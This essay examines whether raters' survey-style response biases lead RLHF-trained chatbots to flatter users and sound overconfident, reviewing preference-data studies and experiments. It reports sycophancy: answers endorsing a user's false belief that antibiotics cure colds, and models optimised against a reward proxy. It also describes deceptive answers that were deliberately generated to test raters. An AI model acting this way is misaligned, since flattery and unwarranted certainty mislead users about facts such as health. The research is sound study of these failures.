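# Survey response biases as a source of sycophancy and overconfidence in preference-trained models

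## How ratings train a model, and how survey answers go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people are likely to prefer. Developers use it for chatbots because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can pick the better of two answers. ChatGPT made RLHF famous, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to work from 2011 on software agents that learned from comparisons between behaviours instead of from a hand-written score.

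Chatbots trained this way often agree with what the user already believes and sound surer than their accuracy justifies. One possible explanation comes from survey research. People answering questionnaires tend to agree with what they read, get tired, and trust whoever sounds certain. Raters, the people who judge a chatbot's answers for training or evaluation, are also answering questions. If they make the same errors, the training may pass those errors on to the chatbot.

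### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a second model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model.

Suppose a user tells a language model that she takes antibiotics for every cold and that each cold clears up within a week. She wonders whether to ask for a stronger drug. The model produces two answers. Answer A explains that viruses cause colds, that antibiotics do nothing against them, and that most colds pass in about a week anyway. Answer B congratulates her on finding what works for her body and suggests that she ask her doctor about a stronger prescription.

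A rater reads two answers and picks the better one. The interface may offer a graded scale, such as the eight-point scale from the AI company Anthropic's early work that Lambert describes in *Preference Data*. That scale has no midpoint, so the rater cannot declare a tie. For training, the developers kept only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. This record is called a preference label. It doesn't show whether either answer is right, since the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one.

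Developers use a large set of such labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The bridge between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of one answer beating another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

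If A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, then d is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the chance that a rater picks A is 1/1.45, or 69%. Equal rewards give 50%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change these percentages. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and an unexpected choice moves them more than an expected one. In this example, a choice of B would push the two rewards together more than twice as strongly as a choice of A would push them apart.

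The same formula can also be used to infer rewards from ratings. If 60% of raters choose the congratulatory answer B, the rewards that fit best put B ahead by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41. The gap is the same whether those raters valued B's kindness, skimmed both answers, or themselves believe that antibiotics cure colds, because the formula has one reward for each answer and no term for the rater. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists the factors that one number therefore has to reflect: honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface the rater used.

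In the last step the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers do not let this run freely. They maximise

reward − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. (Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives the usual measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence.) The penalty exists because a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases the stand-in too far gets worse. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic met an early case, which they report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Many of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever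 a user expressed any displeasure at all. They put this down to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly cured it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

RLHF is now only one part of a chatbot's later training. Lambert also lists instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as the correct answer to a sum, supplies the reward. Other AI models now provide some of the preference labels too, but the leading laboratories do not disclose what share. Human judgment still has the most influence on qualities that no automatic check can measure, which Lambert describes as largely style and subtle preferences. These include warmth towards the user and how certain an answer sounds.

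### Sycophancy and overconfidence

Sycophancy means endorsing the user's stance, or flattering the user, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A stance is a belief or opinion that the user's message states or implies. In the example, the user's stance is that antibiotics have been curing her colds. Answer B endorses it and adds a compliment. Agreement and courtesy are not faults in themselves. Users are often right, and Answer A could open with sympathy for the cold and still be a good answer.

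Overconfidence means expressing more certainty than the model's accuracy warrants. A model that gives the dates of a hundred minor battles, says "definitely" each time, and gets seventy right is overconfident. If it said "probably" instead, the same accuracy would raise no complaint. Overconfidence breaks a familiar norm in the field. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats a definition in which an honest model gives accurate information and expresses "appropriate levels of uncertainty".

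Sycophancy and overconfidence can occur separately. A model may flatter a user in hedged language, or flatly contradict a user and be wrong. Explaining one fault therefore doesn't automatically explain the other. For example, a bias towards agreeable answers would not by itself make a model sound certain about battles.

### The four steps of answering a question

Survey methodologists have a standard account of how people answer questions. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) summarises it for machine-learning researchers as four steps: comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. For example, a respondent goes through these steps to answer a health survey question about when they last visited a health care professional.

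The respondent has to understand the question, and may wonder whether a dentist counts. She has to search her memory, and may miss the visit in March. She has to combine what she remembers into an answer, and may not make the effort. Finally, she has to fit "about fourteen months ago" to the options offered, and may find that none suits or choose one more respectable than the truth. Respondents also go back and forth between these steps, as when a list of options reminds them of something they had forgotten.

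Eckman and colleagues explain that respondents do not always have a fixed opinion to retrieve when they answer an opinion question. Instead, they may form one when asked, and the wording, the answer options and the preceding questions all shape it. Some respondents also save effort by taking the first acceptable option (satisficing) or by saying yes whatever the question (acquiescence).

A rater who compares the two answers about antibiotics goes through the same steps. The instruction might ask which answer is more helpful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater will read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. The rater then needs to recall what antibiotics do, which she may never have known. She has to weigh A's accuracy against B's warmth. If she finds the two about equal,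 a scale without a midpoint still makes her choose one. Some of these problems favor B. A rater who reads "helpful" as supportive has a reason to prefer B, and one who lacks the medical knowledge can judge little except manner, where B has the advantage.

A response bias is a systematic gap between what people answer and what the question should measure. Unlike noise, it has a consistent direction. In their statistical review of RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. Independent errors in both directions tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, though they blur the differences between rewards. A bias that most raters share does not cancel out, however many labels the developers collect.

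### How far rating resembles a survey

Eckman and colleagues note that a rater, like a web survey respondent, sees a prompt and a set of closed answer choices, and that the question may concern a fact or an opinion. Both kinds of data collection need answers that capture people's real judgments and participants who represent the relevant population.

A survey respondent answers many different questions and then finishes, while a rater judges one similar item after another and often continues until she chooses to stop. This difference should make some biases worse in ratings. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) suggest that repetition leaves raters more exposed than respondents to fatigue and boredom.

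Another difference is that surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while raters judge something outside themselves. This contrast is weaker in RLHF than in labelling photographs of bicycles, for example, because choosing the better answer leaves room for personal opinion. For sycophancy, it matters a good deal whose views are at issue. Some raters write the prompt and then judge the replies, so any flattery is aimed at them. Others judge replies to a stranger and may have no stake in the stranger's beliefs. Lambert treats it as an open question whether the same person should write the prompts and judge the replies.

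Surveys and ratings also differ in purpose. A survey estimates something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, and an error in that estimate does not spread to other questions. Ratings supply examples from which a model learns a pattern that it will apply to prompts no rater has seen. A reward model trained on the preference for B may also favor congratulation in answers about tax or poetry.

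Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express part of this contrast in equations. In classical measurement theory the true value belongs to the respondent, such as the hours of television she watched last week, whereas in labelling it belongs to the item. They divide the error around that value into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the rater, and passing states such as tiredness. They estimate all three on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four raters had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The chance of error varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between raters (0.30) and least between rounds of rating (0.22). Label error therefore has a structure, as survey error does. But four raters are too few to show reliably how raters differ, and the task involved no user to please.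 The study also counted a label as an error when it departed from the consensus, so a mistake that all four raters shared, such as a general weakness for flattery, would have counted as correct.

Finally, raters, unlike respondents to an opinion poll, receive instructions on what to think. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, the practice by which platforms decide what may appear on them. RLHF elicits, filters and aggregates judgements as a survey does, and the result determines which outputs a model may produce, as in moderation. They draw on a critical reading of what OpenAI has published since 2017 about its alignment work, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters. They find that RLHF, judged as a survey, falls short on construct validity (whether the question measures the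 thing it names), on defining the population, and on aggregating and interpreting the answers. CNTR's *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), a comment from a technology-responsibility centre at Brown University, states more bluntly that companies commonly screen raters for agreeable preferences and then tell them what their preferences should mean.

Instructions could weaken the case that survey biases affect ratings. A rater told to put truth before tone has less room to reward flattery than a member of the public given no instructions. This depends on what the instructions say and whether raters read them. Eckman and colleagues report that respondents tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already understand the term. Everybody thinks they understand "helpful", so raters may skip its definition. Lambert adds that sycophancy reflects human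 tendencies that developers often wouldn't think to include in their written criteria.

How raters are selected and instructed also bears on what should count as an error. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or hold authority of their own as representatives of the public. A rater who picks B because it is kinder has failed to extend the judgement of designers who wanted accuracy, and has supplied poor evidence about antibiotics. If raters have authority, her choice is harder to dismiss, and a developer who "corrects" it is overruling her. This is less of a problem when the user's stance is plainly false, as here, than when it concerns politics or taste.

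### Five premises

The claim that survey response biases make models sycophantic and overconfident is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. **Raters behave like respondents.** Comparing two answers involves the same four steps as answering a questionnaire and goes wrong at the same places, in spite of screening and instructions.
2. **Raters show the known biases.** The tendencies to agree, to save effort and to trust confidence appear in preference labels as well as in questionnaires.
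3. **The biases favour particular kinds of answer.** For sycophancy, they must on balance help answers that endorse the user's stance or flatter the user; for overconfidence, answers that sound certain.
4. **Reward models learn this.** The favoured trait earns a higher reward on prompts that no rater has seen.
5. **Training enlarges it.** The finished chatbot shows the trait more strongly than the model it started as.

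The third premise does not follow from the second. Suppose tired raters often click on whichever answer is on the left. This bias is familiar from questionnaires, but if the interface places answers at random, it helps A as often as B, and the reward model learns nothing about flattery from it.

The premises about reward models and training would hold for any regularity in the labels, including one produced by attentive raters who prefer kind answers after consideration. Kaufmann and colleagues list among the possible pitfalls of RLHF that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, whatever those errors are. Proof that training amplifies what raters reward would therefore not explain why they rewarded it. Only evidence about the raters can explain that, and the obvious place to look is the best-known bias, the tendency to say yes.

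## Acquiescence: agreeing with a statement is not agreeing with a user

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. A respondent may agree with "Most politicians are honest" and, later in the same survey, agree with "Most politicians are dishonest". More than a hundred studies have found some people who answer like this. Zena (2021), writing for the website Clearer Thinking, cites an estimate that the tendency affects 10 to 20% of research participants.

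Acquiescence and sycophancy both involve too much agreement, but a survey respondent agrees with a questionnaire and a sycophantic model agrees with its user. A rater who helps train the model may be agreeing with neither, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model learned acquiescence from people.

### Measuring the tendency to say yes

A single "agree" could be sincere, so researchers reverse the statement, and some give both versions to the same people. The psychologist Douglas Jackson did this with a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes whose statements were all worded in the same direction. People who agreed with the originals should have rejected his reversed versions, but they tended to agree with those as well.

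The alternative is to split the sample at random and show one half the statement and the other half its reversal. If nobody acquiesces, the share who agree with the statement should equal the share who disagree with its reversal. Hill and Roberts (2022), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, compared the two versions of 53 questions across six surveys in the United States and China. In one survey, 64% of respondents agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails in the Clinton investigation. Of those who instead read that he had kept the discovery to himself, 22% disagreed. The second version does more than negate the first, so a respondent could reject both. Hill and Roberts therefore set aside 18 questions with imperfect reversals. Respondents still leaned towards yes on all of the other 35.

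The largest gap they report among American respondents concerned the Trump administration's proposed cut to food stamps. Some people estimated the probability that the proposed cut was more than $60 billion, and others the probability that it was less. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but in a nationally representative panel they added up to 146%, even though respondents could earn money for accuracy.

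The size of the effect also depends on who answers. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated one set of these questions, about real and invented news from the 2016 election. The gap between the two wordings was 14.7 percentage points among the original respondents, who were recruited through the online platform Lucid. It was 11.7 points in a new Lucid sample and 4.9 points in a sample from a better-run panel.

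Hill and Roberts originally reported more acquiescence among less educated people, as earlier research had. But the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, and these values had produced the result. Hill and Roberts (2025) published a correction under the same title. The main finding stood, but acquiescence was now higher among more educated people. Cruz and colleagues investigated this puzzling link and did not find it on the better panel. They concluded that some people on the cheaper platform had invented postgraduate degrees and clicked carelessly. The link was weaker, but still present, among people who had passed every attention check.

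Developers who hire raters online may face the same problem. A minority of careless or dishonest workers could account for much of what looks like a general human tendency to agree. If so, it matters a good deal where developers recruit their raters.

### Why people agree

One explanation is politeness. People learn that agreeing makes them likeable, and they may defer to an interviewer of higher status. But politeness can't fully explain the gaps above, because they come from online surveys with no interviewer. Another explanation is low effort, since "agree" is easy to answer without thinking. This fits the careless clicking that Cruz and colleagues suspect.

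A third explanation is that people may first look for reasons why a statement could be true. Someone who reads that a budget cut exceeded $60 billion may remember that the administration wanted to reduce welfare, find the figure plausible, and stop before considering reasons against it. Had she read the opposite statement, she might have remembered that Congress resists large cuts. Her answer depends on which reasons the wording brings to mind, even though she is neither flattering the researcher nor clicking at random.

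This third explanation suggests that people acquiesce most when they know least. According to Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, psychologists originally defined the trait as agreement with items that a person is at a loss to answer. The survey evidence partly supports this explanation. The food stamp question, where few people could know the figure, produced a huge gap. A notorious rumour from the 2024 campaign, that the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed reports of people eating pets, produced no significant gap on Cruz and colleagues' better panel. However, Cruz and colleagues also found no correlation between acquiescence and scores on a four-question test of political knowledge. Such a short test may not measure whether someone knows about a particular claim, but the result is some evidence against a simple account in which ignorance makes people agree.

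### The sceptics

In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer called response styles, including acquiescence, a "great myth". One objection associated with him is that different measures of acquiescence barely correlate. If some people had a general tendency to agree, those who agreed too often on one questionnaire should also do so on another. *ACQUIESCENT RESPONSE TENDENCY* (2005) replies that researchers should still guard against the bias, because when a questionnaire's statements are all worded in the same direction, any result could reflect either acquiescence or what the questionnaire is meant to measure. That is a good reason to reverse some statements, but it doesn't show that a general trait exists. Damarin and Messick (1965) reviewed the correlational studies in *Response Styles as Personality Variables* and concluded that more than one disposition underlies the results.

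*Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article from the same dispute, takes a middle position. It finds a large response bias in authoritarianism questionnaires, whose statements are ambiguous and all scored in the same direction, but not in the MMPI, a long personality inventory. It explains this by proposing that people tend to agree when they are uncertain, which would make acquiescence depend on the question as much as on the person.

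A more recent online test by Clearer Thinking supports the sceptics. Zena gave a personality questionnaire to 703 Americans, who answered on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The average answer was 0.34, so people leaned towards agreement. Putting "disagree" at the top of the scale for half of them made no significant difference. Whether a statement was flattering mattered more. On average, people agreed with statements describing desirable traits and disagreed with those describing undesirable ones. Across 15 pairs of opposites, such as "I tell the truth" and "I tell a lot of lies", the average answer was only 0.03.

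Much apparent acquiescence may therefore be social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Zena adds that some people may have the good qualities they claim. The test doesn't refute Hill and Roberts, though, because the uncertainty account would predict little acquiescence on a personality questionnaire. People know far more about whether they tell lies than about the food stamp budget.

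### Choosing between two answers

Survey researchers often recommend avoiding acquiescence by not asking people whether they agree with a statement. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, instead asks which of two opposite statements is more likely to be true. Hill and Roberts consider this better than the usual agree-disagree format, as long as respondents do not see either option as the agreeable one.

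RLHF already has raters compare two answers, so they have no statement to accept or reject. Choosing A is no more a "yes" than choosing B, so acquiescence in the literal sense, a tendency to agree with statements, should have little effect on the choice.

In the antibiotics example, answer A corrects the user and answer B congratulates her. B is clearly the agreeable answer, but it agrees with the user, not with whoever asked the rater to compare the two. Acquiescence would predict a preference for B only if people who say yes to questionnaires also like to see other people told yes. None of the survey experiments above tests whether they do.

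### Where raters do say yes or no

Literal acquiescence can affect ratings wherever raters judge one thing at a time. For example, chatbot users may click a thumbs-up button or say whether an answer was helpful, quality checkers may answer "Is this answer correct?", and a person may only have to approve a label that an AI model proposed.

A habit of saying yes need not favour sycophantic answers. Suppose that 70% of careful raters would approve one answer and 40% another, and that 15% of all raters approve everything. The approval rates become 74.5% and 49%. The gap narrows from 30 points to 25.5, but the better answer still leads. Acquiescence would do more harm if it were stronger for some answers than others, for example if raters tended to approve claims they could not check. Plausible errors would then gain more than obvious ones.

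Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people approve suggested labels. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked, "Is this correct?" The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions by hand, so they knew which were wrong. Every worker saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the worker's group, and the other seven included four errors. Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and half could earn a bonus for accuracy.

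Workers caught 82% of the errors in which the figure itself was garbled, for instance by confused digits, and about 77% of those that took a real figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot, and approved the rest.

The workers seem to have judged a suggested figure by how well it appeared to match the table, which sometimes led them to approve it and sometimes to reject it. The previous result looks like the behaviour of Messick's respondents, who agree when they don't know what to answer, but the responses to another table count against that reading. Its suggested figure was correct, but recognising this required technical knowledge of how companies report the emissions from their electricity. Only 21% of workers got it right, and the rest rejected the correct figure.

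Having to supply a correction made workers reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement in the raw data (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The drop in rejections reflects the extra work of rejecting a suggestion more than a tendency to agree. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference.

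Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a favourable view of it missed more errors. Trust in the source of the suggestions would produce this pattern, but a general habit of agreement would not obviously do so. The experiment can't fully separate the two because it didn't include the reverse question, "Is this wrong?" It also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

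These workers were agreeing with what they thought was an AI, not with a user. Their approvals could put one model's mistakes into the next model's training data, but would not teach the next model to agree with whatever its user believes.

### Four reasons to choose the agreeable answer

Four tendencies can make a rater seem to agree too often. Each is triggered by something different, so in principle an experiment can tell them apart.

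| Tendency | What the rater favours | What would change her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | A yes to the statement in front of her | Reversing the statement |
| Self-agreement | The answer that matches her own belief | A change in her own belief |
| Courtesy towards the user | The answer that supports the user or saves face | A change in the user's stance |
| Social desirability | The answer that makes her look like a good rater | A change in who sees her ratings, or in what they value |

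Consider three raters who compare the answers about antibiotics. Ana believes that antibiotics cure colds, Ben is a pharmacist, and Chloe has no idea.

Ana may choose B out of self-agreement, because A looks wrong to her, without considering the user's feelings. Suppose a different user writes that he refuses antibiotics for colds because they do not work on viruses. One answer confirms this and the other tells him he is mistaken. Ana will tend to prefer the answer that contradicts him. Both of her labels favor the belief that antibiotics work on colds, but only the first favors agreeing with the user, so they teach a reward model a medical error rather than a habit of agreement.

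Ben knows that A is right, so ignorance can't explain it if he still chooses B. He may feel that the user needs encouragement, or that A would embarrass her. This is courtesy, the tendency closest to sycophancy as defined here, because Ben rewards endorsement of a stance he knows is false. He has no such conflict with the second user, since the accurate answer is also the agreeable one.

Chloe resembles an acquiescing respondent more than the other raters do. She doesn't know enough to judge the answers, so she looks for other clues. The user says that every cold cleared up within a week, and Chloe may take this as evidence. She may also try to remember friends who recovered after taking antibiotics, much as a respondent searches for reasons to accept a statement. If she also believes the second user, she will side with the user both times. Her labels would then train the model to agree with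 users, even though she was not being polite or favoring her own opinion. But she could just as easily be swayed by the medical explanation in A, or by whichever answer sounds more confident.

Social desirability can push any of them either way. Ben may choose A to look competent if he expects another pharmacist to review his work, or B if he thinks the company wants warmth. In surveys, this pressure can work against agreement. When researchers asked 8,290 people in seven countries about conspiracy theories, an indirect method revealed more belief than direct questions did, because respondents were hiding beliefs they thought disreputable. Ana might likewise choose A, against her own opinion, if she suspects it is the respectable choice.

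A single label for B therefore gives very little evidence of why the rater chose it. Finding out would require varying the user's stance and knowing what the rater believes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) draw a similar distinction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study a preference for whatever stance the user signals, not a general tilt towards one side of a debate. This preference can favour opposite views in response to opposite prompts. They name self-agreement and a liking for supportive, face-saving answers as possible sources.

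### When raters judge answers to their own prompts

Self-agreement can produce this preference for the user's side if the raters are the users. A person who writes a prompt usually shares the stance in it, so an answer that matches her own belief also agrees with the user. Self-agreement doesn't seem to produce the preference when raters judge other people's prompts, since Ana sides with her own view whoever is asking.

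Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers than when independent raters judge them. They call the first arrangement author-coupled labelling.

A made-up example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that 30% of people believe that antibiotics cure colds, and that everyone chooses the answer matching their own belief 80% of the time. Nobody cares about courtesy. If strangers judge the two answers, B wins

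0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

or 38% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward of B minus the reward of A is then ln(0.38/0.62), about −0.49, and the correction comes out ahead. If the users themselves judge, everyone who sent this prompt holds the false belief. B wins 80% of the time, and the difference becomes ln(0.8/0.2), about +1.39.

When the user rightly says that antibiotics don't work on colds, strangers prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time and authors prefer it 80% of the time. In both cases, strangers tend to prefer the answer with the same view of antibiotics, while authors tend to prefer the answer that agrees with the user. The authors' labels could therefore teach a reward model that agreement is good.

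However, using independent raters does not correct for popular errors. If 70% of people held the false belief, they would also prefer B, by 62% to 38%. Nor would it remove the effect of courtesy, which doesn't depend on a shared belief.

Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture. They score agreeing and correcting answers with existing public reward models, and do not compare labels from authors with labels from strangers. That comparison would be fairly easy to run, but a difference would not prove that self-agreement caused it, because an author who reads answer B also receives the compliment and may enjoy it. Adding a third group of strangers who share the author's belief would help. If they chose B as often as the authors did, self-agreement would be a sufficient explanation. A higher rate among the authors would suggest that being the one flattered matters too.

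The thumbs-up button combines several of these problems. The rater nearly always wrote the prompt herself, and she is judging a single answer that may have agreed with her.

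## Evidence that raters prefer answers that agree

Ana, Ben and Chloe are hypothetical, but researchers have studied whether real raters favour answers that agree with them. They have searched existing preference labels for traits that preferred answers share, and run experiments in which people receive either flattering or critical answers.

### What won in Anthropic's data

Most later work starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team at Anthropic that first circulated in 2023. The team took 15,000 random comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected. For each pair of answers, they asked the language model GPT-4 to answer 24 questions, such as which answer was more truthful, funnier or more polite, and let it reply that the two were equal. One question was which answer agreed better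 with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs explicitly stated by the human", and another was which agreed better with implied ones.

Sharma and colleagues then estimated how much each trait contributed to winning, with a Bayesian logistic regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f represents one trait and is +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each w is that trait's weight. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but a weighted sum of traits replaces the difference in rewards. "Bayesian" means that the method starts by assuming every weight is close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then departs from that assumption only as far as the choices justify.

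This formula uses only a short list of nameable traits, yet it predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of the comparisons held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time.

Raters rewarded matching the user's views most. An answer that did this better than its rival, and was otherwise equal, won about 56% of the time instead of 50%. Raters also favored answers that were more authoritative, empathetic, relevant and truthful, in that order, though they rewarded truthfulness only slightly less than agreement. They also rewarded assertiveness, since the question put to GPT-4 described authoritative answers as confident or forceful and possibly lacking nuance.

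The ranking of the top predictors is not firm. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis leaving out a sixth of the data at a time, then one trait at a time. Agreement was always among the strongest predictors, but authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. Agreement also had an advantage because its score combines the effects of two questions, about stated and implied views, while every other trait's score comes from one.

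The result is also harder to interpret because the questions covered preferences as well as beliefs. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe and gets one, the answer matches her preference without being sycophantic. The regression does control for truthfulness, but only as far as GPT-4 could detect it.

### Agreement that the user deserved

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) returned to the same data to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They used a language model to classify whether the user's claim was valid and then rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 answers, the model's labels for whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

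They applied it to two more collections. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In Community Alignment, raters from five countries choose among four answers.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
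| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and others, who analyzed four preference datasets and found more flattery in the preferred answers, but again by small margins.

Much of this preference was for agreeing with people who were right. In Anthropic's data, the gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. Raters who simply preferred correct answers would produce a similar pattern. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral and personal claims was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the answer that pushed back.

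Chatbot Arena is the exception, with a gap of 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 points for invalid moral or personal ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That is fair for the average, but Chatbot Arena visitors favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral or personal claims, where agreeing does harm.

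These gaps are not adjusted for other differences between the answers. An agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more complete. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually came from different models, so visitors may have voted for the warmer model because it was better in other ways.

### Fifty thousand votes and two odds ratios

Prolific tries to remove that problem in *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026), which draws on a continuing project in which members of the public in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models and say which they prefer. The analysis of sycophancy covers 49,383 decisive votes on 51 models. The odds ratio for the effect of sycophancy is 1.33 when all votes are pooled and 1.12 after controlling for each model's general strength.

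The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so an answer that wins 60% of the time has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio is the number the odds are multiplied by when something changes. Here the change is an increase of one standard deviation in how much more sycophantic one answer is than the other, which is roughly a typical difference. If both answers start with a 50% chance of winning, an odds ratio of 1.33 raises the more sycophantic answer's chance to 57%, and a ratio of 1.12 raises it to 53%.

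Pooling can inflate the ratio because it mixes differences between answers with differences between models. Suppose that a strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time, whether or not either of them flatters the user. Suppose also that the strong model gives the more flattering answer in three quarters of their contests. The more flattering answer then wins

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60

or 60% of the time, although no rater cares about flattery. Controlling for model strength removes the illusion, because the strong model wins 70% of the time both when it is the more flattering and when it isn't.

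The control lowers the ratio from 1.33 to 1.12, which implies that the more flattering answers came, on balance, from models that win more often. Prolific's explanation is that some weak models happen to be sycophantic, but that would make the pooled ratio lower, not higher. Prolific elsewhere places the most flattering models near the bottom of its ranking and does not reconcile this with the fall in the ratio. If some models win often partly because they flatter, the control also removes some of the real preference, and 1.12 is a little too low.

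Prolific contrasts this result with a larger preference for substance. It counts a "taste win" when the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering, and a "cheap win" when a less effective answer wins while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common, and longer answers won slightly less often. But taste wins led cheap wins by only about 10 percentage points of all votes in mid-2025, and by about 6 in 2026. Given the 2.5 to 1 ratio, the two categories together cover well under a third of votes, and the rest did not clearly test substance against length or flattery.

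"Substance" here means achieving the user's goal, which isn't the same as being accurate. The woman with the cold wants a stronger drug, so an answer that helps her ask for one could score high on both substance and sycophancy.

There are also reasons to treat the source with caution. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that ordinary people have good judgement. A language model, rather than a person, scored the conversations for sycophancy and substance. And no scholarly paper reports the result in full. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the project's method in detail and analyses an earlier round with 28 models, but its main results concern how the models rank and how that ranking varies with age. It also reports that people sought information in 71.5% of conversations and personal advice in 10.5%,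 so an average over all conversations may be a poor guide to the personal ones, where flattery is most tempting.

### A correction against a persuasive error

The evidence above comes from labels that people gave for other reasons, but Sharma and colleagues also ran a direct test. They assembled 266 misconceptions, about half from existing collections and half written by GPT-4 and then checked. In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. For example, one user says that the sun looks yellow from space. One answer explains that the atmosphere makes the sun look yellow. The other agrees with the user and claims that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white.

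Five online workers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They saw the prompt and the two answers, were told little more than to choose the better one, and were not allowed to look anything up. To make the false answers convincing, the researchers told a model to deceive its readers subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

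The workers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that another model, Claude 2, assigned to each misconception being true. The easiest group included claims such as "climate change is a hoax". The hardest included the claims that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking and that kindergarten is crucial for children's development. Informed people could disagree about both, and the researchers accept that some of their misconceptions may be true. If one is true, a worker who correctly preferred the answer agreeing with it would be counted as preferring sycophancy.

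The experiment shows that laypeople can fall for a well-written falsehood. It is weaker evidence that they prefer agreement, because the user always held the false belief. If the user had correctly said that the sun looks white from space, the same workers might have chosen the same false answer even though it contradicted the user. Without that reversed condition, the experiment does not rule out that the user's stance made no difference.

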